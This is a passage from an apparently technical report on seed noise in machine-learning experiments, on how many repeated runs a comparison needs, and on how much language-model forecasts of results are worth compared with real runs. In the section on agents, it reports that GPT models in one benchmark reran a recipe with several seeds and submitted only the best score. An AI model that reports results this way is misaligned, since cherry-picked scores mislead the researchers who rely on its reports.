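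Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate how much ideas change the score, because every slope in the table is below 1. But even an oracle would have a slope below 1. The most extreme results are partly luck, and the oracle does not predict luck. For any forecaster whose predictions are right on average, this slope equals R². The slope for Opus 5.5 is higher than its R², and dividing R² by the slope shows how large the actual change is, on average, for each unit of predicted change:

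0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1, the actual gain is thus about 0.8 on average. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other models. Anyone acting on a prediction should therefore shrink it slightly.

### What records of past experiments add

The clearest evidence that today's forecasters miss predictable things comes from giving them more information. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings, using almost 172,000 GPU-hours. The settings included pretraining small language models, reinforcement learning for programming, and making a finished model run faster. Each record describes a change to a reference recipe and the gain it produced.

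Claude Opus 5 then predicted the gains from changes it had not seen. Without records of other changes, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains in five settings. With records from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, records from different settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

The records improved forecasts more than extra reasoning or a better model did. For OLMo3-100M, a small language model, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level without records improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, it reached 0.89 at the lowest effort. Among 13 models, the worst with records did better than the best without them. The noise in the test results was the same throughout, so all of this improvement came from reducing ignorance.

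A model can also learn from records through fine-tuning. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 497,000 executed programs. It predicted 78% of the validation scores of new programs to within 5%, compared with 19% for the better of two much larger models without this training. But the new programs addressed the same tasks as the old ones, and copying the score of the most similar old program was right 56% of the time.

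Wang and colleagues repeated only the reference recipes, not the modified ones. They used three seeds for each of the five pretraining settings, 21 runs for math distillation, in which a model learns mathematics from its own solutions, and four runs for inference speed. They warn that these repeats don't measure the noise of modified recipes, but the repeats still allow a rough estimate of the floor, which is about 0.80σ for the average absolute error. Errors in the pretraining settings are in bits per byte, a version of the loss that can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently.

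| Setting | Error without records | Error with records | Rough floor | Error with records, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Records from the same setting* | | | | |
| OLMo3-100M | 0.0293 | 0.0203 | 0.0043 | 4.7 |
| Math distillation (points) | 1.58 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Inference speed (tokens per second) | 13.2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| *Records from other settings* | | | | |
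| OLMo3-100M | 0.0111 | 0.0093 | 0.0043 | 2.1 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.0079 | 0.0086 | 0.0041 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.0040 | 1.9 |
| Marin | 0.0094 | 0.0082 | 0.0027 | 3.0 |
| Nanochat | 0.0279 | 0.0270 | 0.0045 | 5.9 |

OLMo3-100M appears twice because the two tests used different sets of changes. On Marin, the rank correlation was only 0.50 even with records. The forecast errors there were three times the rough noise floor, so noise alone does not explain the low correlation.

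Three seeds are too few to estimate the noise in a single pretraining setting reliably. If all five settings are equally noisy, pooling their repeats gives a σ of 0.0050, with a 95% range from 0.0035 to 0.0088. The floor would then be between 0.0028 and 0.0070, and at the upper end the forecasts for Qwen3 would already be close to it. The estimate for math distillation is firmer because it uses 21 runs. The floor there should lie between 0.36 and 0.68 points, compared with a forecast error of 0.91. Changes that make training less stable would raise the floor in any of these settings.

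### The median or the next run

Studies also differ in what they ask a forecaster to predict. Wang and colleagues ask for the median gain a recipe would produce over many runs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, ask for the result of one particular run, and they specify in the prompt that this is not an average or median across seeds.

In theory the floor is zero for predicting the median and about 0.80σ for predicting a single run. In practice the difference mostly disappears, because Wang and colleagues compare each prediction with only one run. In the other study, knowing the seed helps little or not at all, so the median is still the best prediction for the next run. The best prediction is therefore the same for both targets and receives the same score. Only the interpretation changes, because a prediction that misses the run by 0.004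 bits per byte may match the median exactly.

Lin and colleagues used the forecasts in place of real experiments. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to language models and rewarded it according to the gains GPT-6 Sol predicted from past records. At three points in training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records.

To check the forecasts, four proposals were executed for each of 60 test situations. GPT-6 Sol ranked two proposals for the same situation correctly 61–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without repeated runs of each proposal, we can't tell how close this is to the best possible accuracy. If the true means of two proposals typically differ by half a run-to-run standard deviation, the best possible accuracy is 64%, and the forecasts are about as good as they can be. If the means differ by two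 standard deviations, the best possible accuracy is 92%.

The seed noise measured by Lin and colleagues does not establish how close forecasters come to the floor, because they ran each reference recipe only three times. For a language model of one size, the standard deviation across runs was 0.0011 bits per byte with 2 billion training tokens and 0.0056 with 4 billion. With three runs at each token count, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the true noise were the same.

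Another of their experiments does separate ignorance from noise. Late in training, they had GPT-6 Sol rank the same proposals twice, and its accuracy was 46% with the original 100 records and 61% with the updated ones. Both rankings were scored against the same measured results, so noise in those results can't explain the difference.

The other result concerns a change to the number of tokens one of the test models processes in each update. GPT-6 Sol repeatedly predicted that the change would give a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, on a scale that makes different tasks comparable, but the actual average was −1.46. Luck tends to cancel out over many runs, so an error that persists in one direction is a mistake about the recipe. After the researchers added seven trials of the change to the records, the predicted reward fell to −1.66.

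### How much of today's error is removable

In TasteVal, better forecasting could remove at most about half of the best models' error, reducing it from 0.41 to 0.21. If differences between programs that fit the same description add as much variance as training noise does, a forecaster who sees only the description could remove only about a quarter. Showing the forecaster the finished program would remove the uncertainty about which program was run and lower the floor back to 0.21.

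The rough floors for Wang and colleagues' settings suggest that a similar or larger share of the error is removable. With records, that share seems to be between about half and five sixths. In math distillation, which has the most repeats, the central estimate is also about half, but given the uncertainty in σ, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to three fifths.

These shares refer to absolute errors, and the same forecasts look further from the floor when errors are squared. The TasteVal error is about twice the floor, so its square is about four times the floor's square, and about three quarters of the squared error would be removable. Saying that forecasters are "halfway to the limit" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

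Current forecasts of which problems reinforcement learning will fix leave at least 70% of the explainable variance in the average gain unexplained. The share of the error that better forecasting could remove is unknown for single runs and for the ideas that Bansal and colleagues tested. The weaker models in their study could clearly improve, since Opus 5.5 did much better with the same information, but Opus 5.5 itself could be close to the limit or far from it.

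Forecasters have improved most when they had records of similar experiments or another model trained from the same starting point. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that observing the first 20% of training also improves forecasts. This takes computing time, however, and is a different task from forecasting before training starts.

All of these estimates come from experiments much smaller than those at leading AI companies. TasteVal used a single GPU and tasks that its designers chose partly for their low scoring noise. Where some runs succeed and others fail, as with the computer-use agent whose success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, the floor would be a much larger part of the error, and an equally skilled forecaster would have less room to improve.

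## How many repeats a comparison needs

To tell two recipes apart reliably, a researcher needs about 16σ²/δ² runs of each, where σ is the seed noise and δ is the difference between the recipes' true means. Four runs of each are enough if the difference is twice the noise, but a difference half as large as the noise takes about 63. Researchers can often manage with fewer runs by removing some of the noise, but if they skip the repeats, they risk mistaking a lucky run for a better recipe.

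### Deriving the number

Suppose a researcher runs each recipe *n* times and compares the two averages. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between them has a standard deviation, called its standard error, of

σ √(2/n)

The number of runs follows in four steps:

1. The researcher accepts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good recipes will differ this much in 5% of comparisons.
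2. The measured difference follows a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.
3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which statisticians call 80% power, δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Solving δ = 2.80 σ √(2/n) for *n* gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

| Effect | Runs per recipe if σ is known | Runs per recipe if the same runs must also supply σ | Chance of detection with three runs each, σ known |
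|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 6 | 69% |
| σ | 16 | 17 | 23% |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 | 9% |

For Thomas's small language model, σ was about 0.014 nats. Detecting an improvement of 0.007 nats would take 126 runs in total and cost more than $6,000. The new learning-rate schedule lowered the loss by about 5σ, so it needed only one run per recipe. In general, one run per recipe is enough if the effect is at least about 4σ and the researcher already knows σ.

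### What can go wrong with the formula

The formula assumes that both recipes are equally noisy. If they aren't, the sum of their two variances replaces 2σ². Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a small language model in five-minute runs, with ten seeds per recipe. The unchanged recipe had a standard deviation of 11 thousandths of a bit per byte. Halving both the batch size and the depth setting raised it to 112. Comparing these two recipes therefore takes about 51 times as many runs as it would if both were as noisy as the unchanged one. Zanolini and Le had predicted in writing that their runs would show the two changes reinforcing each other, but with the extra noise, the results were compatible with no such interaction.

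The formula also compares averages, which are a poor summary of a recipe when each run either succeeds or fails. Researchers can compare success rates instead, but distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80 runs of each recipe.

A more common problem is that σ is estimated from very few runs. With three runs, the true σ may be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured value, and the required number of runs depends on the square of the true σ. A researcher who calculates that 16 runs are enough may need as few as 5 or as many as 620.

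*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports repeated runs of several unchanged puzzle-solving systems on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles. Three of the systems had three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.70, 1.91 and 2.76 points. By the formula, detecting an effect of 2 points takes 2 runs with the smallest of these values and 30 with the largest. Pooling all 27 runs of nine systems gives a standard deviation of 1.94 points, with a 95% range of 1.46 to 2.87, which means 15 runs, with a range of 9 to 33. These runs started from models that had already finished their main training, so the spread isn't seed noise from pretraining, but the statistics work the same way.

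### A retest of 19 transformer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues retested published changes to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). Each time, they trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on the same data with the same settings, and averaged its accuracy over 12 benchmarks. One of the paper's 20 modifications is the unchanged baseline, which leaves 19 changes. Three baseline runs averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Most of the changes had only one run.

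Of the 19 changes, seven stayed within two standard deviations of the baseline, six did better and six did worse. Some of 19 tests will cross such a line by luck, so Zhao and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Two of the gains and five of the losses remained significant. One of those gains, HybridNorm, then made training diverge with all three seeds in a model with 3 billion weights, so the only remaining gain was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero.

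These counts treat 0.21 points as the true σ, although it comes from three runs. Allowing for this, a single new run has to differ from the baseline average by about five measured standard deviations to reach the 5% level:

4.30 × √(1 + 1/3) = 4.97

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because the standard deviation is so uncertain, and the square root accounts for chance variation in both the new run and the baseline average. A change with no effect has a 23% chance of landing more than two measured standard deviations from that average, so about four of 19 such changes would do so. None of the gains reaches five standard deviations, but the four largest losses easily do.

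The repeated runs are stronger evidence for Softpick than its first run alone. The first run scored 49.22%, and two more seeds scored 49.05% and 49.31%. All three beat the best baseline run, which scored 48.53%. Zhao and colleagues also ran three seeds of QK-Norm, which produced another of the six gains. Pooling the three repeated recipes gives a σ of 0.17 points, which lowers the threshold for a single run to about 0.47 points. Five of the six gains exceed this threshold, although it doesn't correct for having run 19 tests.

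In the larger model, seven changes that had looked promising all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with a single baseline run, so an unusually poor result in that run would have made them all look better.

### Sharing seeds between recipes

With paired seeds, the researcher runs both recipes on the same seeds and averages the differences within pairs. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, luck that affects both runs cancels, and the required number becomes

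n ≈ 15.7 (1 − ρ) σ²/δ²

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, and one of 0.9 cuts it by nine tenths. A negative correlation increases it.

Pairing helps more when the two runs stay similar. Two runs that differ in a single weight can diverge over long training, and changing the recipe disturbs a run much more. Zanolini and Le used the same ten seeds for all four recipes in their experiment. Based on the spread within each recipe, the standard error of the interaction would have been about 40 thousandths of a bit per byte with unpaired runs. The paired analysis gave 37, so pairing saves only about 13% of the runs needed for the same precision.

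Comparing two models on a single shared seed can even be misleading. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) compares two versions of a language model with 123 million weights. With seed 42, the first version led by 0.10 in perplexity. Over three seeds, the second version led by 0.08 on average, which is still within the noise. Seed 42 had given the first version its best final result and the second its worst.

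### Measuring each run more precisely

Part of the noise comes from the test rather than from training, and a larger test reduces it without any new runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these sources for agents trained in small grid worlds. If researchers train *n* seeds and test each on the same *m* maps, *r* times per map, the average score has a variance of

σ²_seed / n + σ²_seed×map / (nm) + σ²_eval / (nmr)

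The first term comes from lasting differences between seeds, the second from seeds that suit some maps better than others, and the third from chance during testing. Training more seeds shrinks all three terms, but repeating the test shrinks only the third.

A larger test set can greatly reduce the number of runs needed or barely change it. For Jordan's 64-epoch image classifiers, the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points on the standard test but only 0.033 on unlimited new images, so an unlimited test would cut the required number of runs about twentyfold. For the 50-million-weight OpenEuroLLM model, the finite test caused only 5% of the variance in loss, so more test text would reduce the number of runs by almost nothing.

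Averaging a run's last few checkpoints removes another part of the noise. Suppose runs differ lastingly with a standard deviation of *b*, and each run's score also fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint with a standard deviation of *c*. The average over *k* checkpoints has a variance of

b² + c²/k

if the fluctuations are independent. When *b* and *c* are equal, averaging five checkpoints saves 40% of the runs. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real saving is smaller, and no number of checkpoints can correct for a run that went badly from early on.

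A comparison can need fewer runs if it uses a smoother score, such as loss instead of accuracy. Heineman and colleagues found that loss often separates models much better than accuracy does, and the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. But loss can understate the harm a change does. In the transformer retest, replacing the usual attention formula with Sigmoid Attention raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

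### Testing several changes in the same runs

A factorial design tests combinations of changes, so every run contributes to several comparisons. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to test five changes to a language model with about 51 million active weights. Five on-or-off changes allow 32 combinations. Sengupta ran a balanced half of these, 16 combinations, with two seeds each, for 32 runs in total.

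Each change is on in 16 runs and off in the other 16. Every other change is on equally often in both groups, so its own average effect cancels. All 32 runs therefore serve each of the five comparisons. The differences between the two seeds, together with three extra runs of one combination, gave a σ of 0.0036 nats, and the standard error of each effect is

0.0036 × √(2/16) = 0.0013 nats

By the sample-size formula, this is enough to detect an effect of about σ. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 96 runs, with 16 for the baseline and 16 for each change.

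| Change | Effect on loss, first seed | Effect on loss, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (each token uses only some parts of the network) | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon (another rule for turning gradients into updates) | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a running memory in place of most attention layers) | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalization | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
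| Gate on the output of attention | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

The design also measures how each pair of the five changes interacts, which makes 15 comparisons in all. To allow for the number of comparisons, Sengupta counts an effect as clear only if it exceeds 0.0043 nats. Four of the five individual effects and six of the ten interactions do.

The gate shows what testing one change at a time can miss. In a single comparison, adding it alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, a drop of nearly four standard errors that is hard to explain by chance. But it brought no benefit when averaged over combinations with the other changes. A researcher who planned to use several of the changes together would have adopted it because of the first test.

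Sengupta needed the repeats to estimate the noise. With the first seed alone, σ could only be inferred from the spread of the effects, which gave about 0.020 nats, nearly six times too high. With that estimate, only three of the five changes would have stood out from the noise.

Running only half of the combinations means that the measured effect of the gate also includes any joint effect of the other four changes. More seeds can't separate the two, but running new combinations can. The standard error assumes that all combinations are equally noisy, and two seeds for each are too few to establish that.

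### Agents that build on luck

AI agents now run many experiments of this kind, and some treat every better score as an improvement. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of eight attempts by agents at the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model to a target loss. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements had really beaten the best result so far in the same attempt. Agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended one that wasn't real.

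Shi and colleagues attribute the false wins to noise, because rerunning one configuration changed the loss more than most configuration changes did. But the 60% doesn't measure seed noise alone, because a change can help without setting a new best, and a logged best can itself be partly luck.

Zanolini and Le tested how easily luck can be mistaken for progress. They renamed a variable in the training program, which doesn't change the computation, and compared single runs of the two versions. The renamed version did better in 8 of 20 comparisons. When they averaged three runs of each version and required a minimum improvement, the renamed version counted as better in none of six comparisons.

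Zanolini and Le also cite a larger study, Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* of November 2026, which ran the unchanged code of a speedrun-like benchmark 693 times. They report that it estimated a one-seed check would mistake about one in seven useless changes for improvements, even if a change had to show a saving of at least 64 training steps to count. At that rate, an agent that tried 100 useless changes would accept about 14 of them.

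Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) had 18 AI models make 153 attempts at a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The instructions slightly overestimated the noise. The agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 attempts, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when they expected the extra runs to be worthwhile. Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one seed.

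In 42 attempts, the agents also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changed the loss slightly, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents began comparing recipes on shared seeds. Sharing seeds can't reduce the noise in a comparison below the same-seed variation, and it may leave more. An agent has to run both recipes on several shared seeds to learn how much of the variation between seeds cancels out.

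To claim a record, an agent had to run its recipe on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand tries, which implies a σ of roughly 0.0013 nats. The comparison between AI models is less precise. After 24 hours, two attempts by the same model were typically 54 steps apart, while the best results of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 differed by only 10 steps. Claude Fable 5 finished almost 200 steps ahead of both, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

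Those agents may have done best for reasons other than measuring noise, since better models probably do many things better. In TasteVal, the strongest humans measured the spread first, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a seed. Yet Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Fable 5.1 was 1.7 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 3.8. Skipping repeats evidently didn't prevent Fable 5.1 from doing well on those tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn had designed to have little scoring noise.

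Repeats can also mislead if the agent keeps only the best one. Shi and colleagues found that GPT models did this in another benchmark, rerunning a recipe with different seeds and submitting the highest score. The best of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the recipe's true mean, so a useless change can look like a solid gain.

### When one run is a reasonable choice

Repeats take computing time that could be used for something else. Each of the 1.2-billion-weight runs in the transformer retest occupied eight processors for about 16 hours. Zhao and colleagues write that they didn't have the budget for eight more runs, which would have given four promising changes three seeds each. For a leading system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, even a second run is hard to justify.

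Some researchers prefer to use their runs for tuning rather than repeats. The OpenEuroLLM team mostly used one seed while it searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes. This can be the better choice, because repeats don't correct a bad setting. If a new architecture needs a lower learning rate than the baseline, running it 20 times at the baseline's rate gives a precise estimate of how it performs when badly tuned.

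Single runs also make sense when a team wants to find a good idea among many. Suppose the team can do 16 runs in total, the true effects of its ideas follow a bell curve centered on zero, and it picks the idea with the best average result. The table shows the expected true effect of the idea it picks.

| Use of 16 runs | Ideas' true effects have a standard deviation of σ | Ideas' true effects have a standard deviation of σ/4 |
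|---|---|---|
| 16 ideas, one run each | 1.25σ | 0.107σ |
| 8 ideas, two runs each | 1.16σ | 0.119σ |
| 4 ideas, four runs each | 0.92σ | 0.115σ |

If the ideas differ a lot, trying more of them is better than repeating a few. Repeats help only when the differences are small compared with the noise, and even then only slightly.

The team still can't trust the winner's score, because picking the highest score favors lucky runs. With 16 single runs and true effects that have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's measured effect is on average 2.5σ, twice its true effect. In a simulation by Zanolini and Le, the measured gains of accepted changes added up to 2.2 times the true gains. The team can get a fairer estimate by testing many ideas once, then repeating only the winner with new seeds and excluding its original run.

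Repeating only the baseline is the safeguard that takes the least compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls this the control condition for every comparison, since it measures how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. If the baseline has many runs and the new recipe is equally noisy, a single run of the new recipe has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 run-to-run standard deviations.

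*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that improve a large recommendation system. In each round, a probe measures how much training varies, and the agents accept a change only if it beats the probe by a fixed margin. They accepted 325 changes this way. The paper treats these as decisions about where to search next, and bases its claim of improvement on a separate live experiment with the final model, in which search volume rose by 0.23%.

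## Whether noise makes running better than forecasting

Noise is a reason to repeat experiments, but it doesn't by itself make running them better than forecasting them. A single run is also a noisy guide to what a recipe usually achieves, so a good enough forecast can be as informative as several runs. Today's best forecasts of small experiments seem to be about as informative as one run at most, and often much less.

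### The argument for running everything

A researcher who distrusts forecasts could argue as follows:

1. The result of a training run depends partly on chance.
2. No forecaster can predict the part that depends on chance.
3. Research decisions often turn on differences of about that size.
4. Forecasts therefore can't settle those decisions.
5. Researchers therefore have to run the experiments, and run them repeatedly.

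This version is a reconstruction made for this report, but people in the field hold parts of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One researcher said that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit because experimental data are noisy, and that past experiments give only limited guidance on what to try next.

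Repeated runs in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning support the first premise. The second is true for practical purposes, since nobody knows how to predict a seed's effect without doing most of the training. Whether the third holds depends on the research. Speedrun contestants compete over differences smaller than σ, but some changes, such as Thomas's new learning-rate schedule, have effects far larger than the noise.

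The fourth step is mistaken. Nobody can predict the luck of a single run, but a choice between recipes depends on the difference between their true means, which luck doesn't affect. The argument would also count against running the experiment once, because the result of one run includes luck that a forecast of the true mean leaves out.

### What a forecast is worth in runs

Suppose a forecaster's errors about a recipe's true mean have a standard deviation of τ and don't lean in either direction. The average of *n* runs misses the true mean with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The two are equally accurate when σ/√n = τ, so the forecast is worth

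n = σ² / τ²

runs. If σ is 0.003 nats, a forecast with a τ of 0.006 is worth a quarter of a run, and one with a τ of 0.0015 is worth four runs. If σ doubles to 0.006 and the forecasts stay as accurate, they are worth one run and 16 runs. Noise therefore makes a forecast more valuable compared with a run. It can also harm the forecaster indirectly, because noisy records of past experiments are harder to learn from.

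Economists have used this measure for almost twenty years. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, wanted to know how useful theories of human behaviour in games are, given that enough data can refute all of them. Nine pairs of people played each of ten randomly generated games. The researchers then calculated how many pairs they would have to watch before the average of those pairs predicted a new pair as well as a theory did. They call this the theory's equivalent number of observations:

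S² / (M − S²)

*M* is the theory's mean squared error in predicting a single pair, and *S*² is the variance between pairs that play the same game. For training runs, *S*² is σ² and *M* is σ² + τ², so the formula reduces to σ²/τ².

For the first 100 rounds of play, *S*² was 0.0320. A simple model of how people learn from rewards had an *M* of 0.0329, so nearly all of its error was noise, and the model was worth 37 pairs. Game theory's classical equilibrium prediction had an *M* of 0.0750 and was worth only 0.7 of a pair, so it was a less accurate guide than watching one pair play.

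Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, apply a similar idea to language models by measuring how many survey responses a conventional learning algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model does. The algorithm needed about 20 responses for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. A forecaster's usefulness on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness on another.

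The same calculation can be applied to forecasts of machine-learning experiments, although the estimates that follow are this reference's own. If a forecaster's average error is *r* times the floor, and both the noise and the forecaster's errors follow bell curves, its forecasts are worth

1 / (r² − 1)

runs. In TasteVal, the best models' error is about 1.94 times the measured floor, which makes a forecast worth about 0.36 of a run. If different programs for the same description add as much variance as training does, and a "run" includes writing a new program, the figure rises to about 1.1. For the forecasts that Wang and colleagues tested with records of past experiments, the rough floors imply values between 0.03 and 0.4. All of these figures are uncertain because they rest on few repeats. But they show that an error of twice the floor, which may sound close to the limit, corresponds to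 only a third of a run.

A third of a run can still be a bargain, since a forecast takes a language model a few minutes at most.

### Combining forecasts with runs

A researcher who has both a forecast and some runs doesn't have to choose between them. The best estimate weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If *f* is the forecast, ȳ is the average of *n* runs and *k* is the forecast's worth in runs, the estimate is

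(k f + n ȳ) / (k + n)

and its error has a standard deviation of σ/√(k + n). Erev and colleagues derive the same weights. The forecast counts as if it were *k* additional runs.

Suppose the forecast is a loss of 3.300 nats and a single run gives 3.305. If the forecast is as informative as a quarter of a run, it gets a fifth of the weight and the combined estimate is 3.304. If it is as informative as four runs, it gets four fifths of the weight and the combined estimate is 3.301.

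The table extends the two cases to a choice between two recipes whose true means differ by 0.003 nats, the same as σ. It assumes that the forecaster's errors about the two recipes are independent.

| | τ = 0.006 | τ = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the forecast | ¼ run | 4 runs |
| Right choice from forecasts alone | 64% | 92% |
| Right choice from one run of each recipe | 76% | 76% |
| Right choice from both together | 79% | 94% |
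| Error of the combined estimate for one recipe | 0.0027 nats | 0.0013 nats |

A forecaster often makes similar errors on similar recipes, and these partly cancel when the recipes are compared. If the errors have correlation ρ, the forecaster's worth for comparing the recipes rises to σ²/(τ²(1 − ρ)) runs of each. With a correlation of 0.75, even the worse forecaster in the table is worth a full run of each recipe.

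It is also possible to work out how accurate a forecast must be to replace the runs entirely. Detecting an effect δ with the usual reliability takes about 15.7σ²/δ² runs of each recipe. A forecast is worth that many runs if

τ = δ / √15.7 ≈ δ / 4

Whether a forecast is accurate enough to settle a decision depends on the size of its error τ relative to the effect, and not on the noise σ. The noise determines only how many runs it would take to settle the decision without a forecast. For an effect of 0.003 nats, τ would have to be below about 0.00075, which neither forecaster in the table achieves. Using the better one reduces the runs needed per recipe from 16 to 12.

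These formulas fail if the forecaster consistently predicts too high or too low. Averaging more runs brings the estimate closer to the true mean, but asking the same forecaster again repeats its error, as Lin and colleagues found with GPT-6 Sol. Checking a forecaster therefore requires some runs, though one set of checks can support many later forecasts of the same kind. The formulas also assume that the forecaster hasn't already seen the runs, since otherwise the same noise would be counted twice.

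### Choosing a recipe

A choice between recipes should depend on their true means, so forecasts can replace some or all of the runs. One way to use a weak forecaster is to screen a long list of ideas and run only those that look best or most uncertain.

A forecast need not be about one specific idea. Knowing how changes of a certain kind usually turn out is also a forecast, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, turn it into a rule for accepting changes. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Suppose that rewrites change accuracy by *m* on average, that their true effects have a standard deviation of *s*, and that the measured gain of a rewrite has noise of *e*. If the noise is independent between rewrites, the expected true gain is positive only if the measured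 gain exceeds

−m e² / s²

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, the true effects spread by 4 points and the noise is 8 points, this threshold is 8 points. Past experience then counts as much as four measurements, so only a large measured gain outweighs it. This situation is realistic, because although the first rewrite of a simple instruction often helped, only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace.

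Hu and Tang then tested a rule of this kind over whole sequences of rewrites, and it did not beat the simple policy of keeping any version that scored higher. With 16 questions, it finished 2.1 points lower on average, give or take 1.1. One possible reason is that the questions stayed the same throughout, so a version that had won partly by luck was hard to beat, which may have made the simple policy cautious too. The noise in these experiments came from the small number of questions rather than from training seeds. Precision weighting gives the best estimate for a single decision, but how much it helps over a long series is less clear.

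### Accepting one particular model

A company that is about to release a model needs to know how that model behaves. It has to train and test the model to find out, because even a perfect forecast would give only the average for the training recipe.

Sahu and Pandey's computer-use agent shows the difference between the two questions. They needed the average across runs to find out how well the recipe works. When they split their repeats into two groups, the average of several seeds in one group predicted the other group's average 1.3 to 1.7 times as accurately as a single run did. But knowing the average would not help a user who received the run that never made the right click.

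Repeats can also help here by giving the company several models to choose from. It then has to test the chosen model again on new questions, because the best score is partly luck. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), for example, AI research agents developed a player for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions seemed to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to select it, but lost 0.7 points on new ones.

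The test must also resemble actual use. A later version of the player nearly doubled its rate of first places in simulation, from 12.8% to 24.2%, but its rating against real opponents fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games, but the player also had a weakness in the early and middle game that did not show up in simulation. Training with more seeds would not have revealed this weakness if the researchers had tested every resulting player in the same simulation.

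### Rare failures

A researcher can learn little about a rare failure from a few runs or from an average. If one run in 100 fails, a researcher needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

No laboratory will train a leading system 299 times, but researchers can develop a theory of why training fails and test it on small systems, where failures are common and runs cost little. Zhang and colleagues took a step toward such a theory by making training runs diverge often enough to study the warning signs and a way to prevent divergence. A theory of this kind can justify more confidence in an untested recipe than a handful of successful runs would, if the large system fails for the same reason as the small ones.

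### Effects far below the noise

Detecting a difference of 0.1σ between two recipes would take about 1,570 runs of each. This usually isn't worth doing, because choosing the wrong recipe worsens the average result by only 0.1σ, much less than the typical variation between runs.

Forecasting can work better than single runs when a team wants to combine many small gains. Suppose it has 50 possible changes, of which half improve the result by 0.1σ and half worsen it by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If the effects simply add up, adopting only the good changes would gain 2.5σ. Comparing one run with each change to one run without it gives the right answer 53% of the time, and adopting the apparent winners gains only 0.14σ on average. Adopting the changes favored by a forecaster that is right 60% of the time would gain 0.5σ on average, without any runs.

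In this example, the noise is a reason to prefer forecasting. The team can then check the whole package. If the good changes together gain 2σ, about four runs with the package and four without are enough to detect the gain. But the effects may not be additive, as Sengupta's experiment showed.

### What noise does to the speed of research

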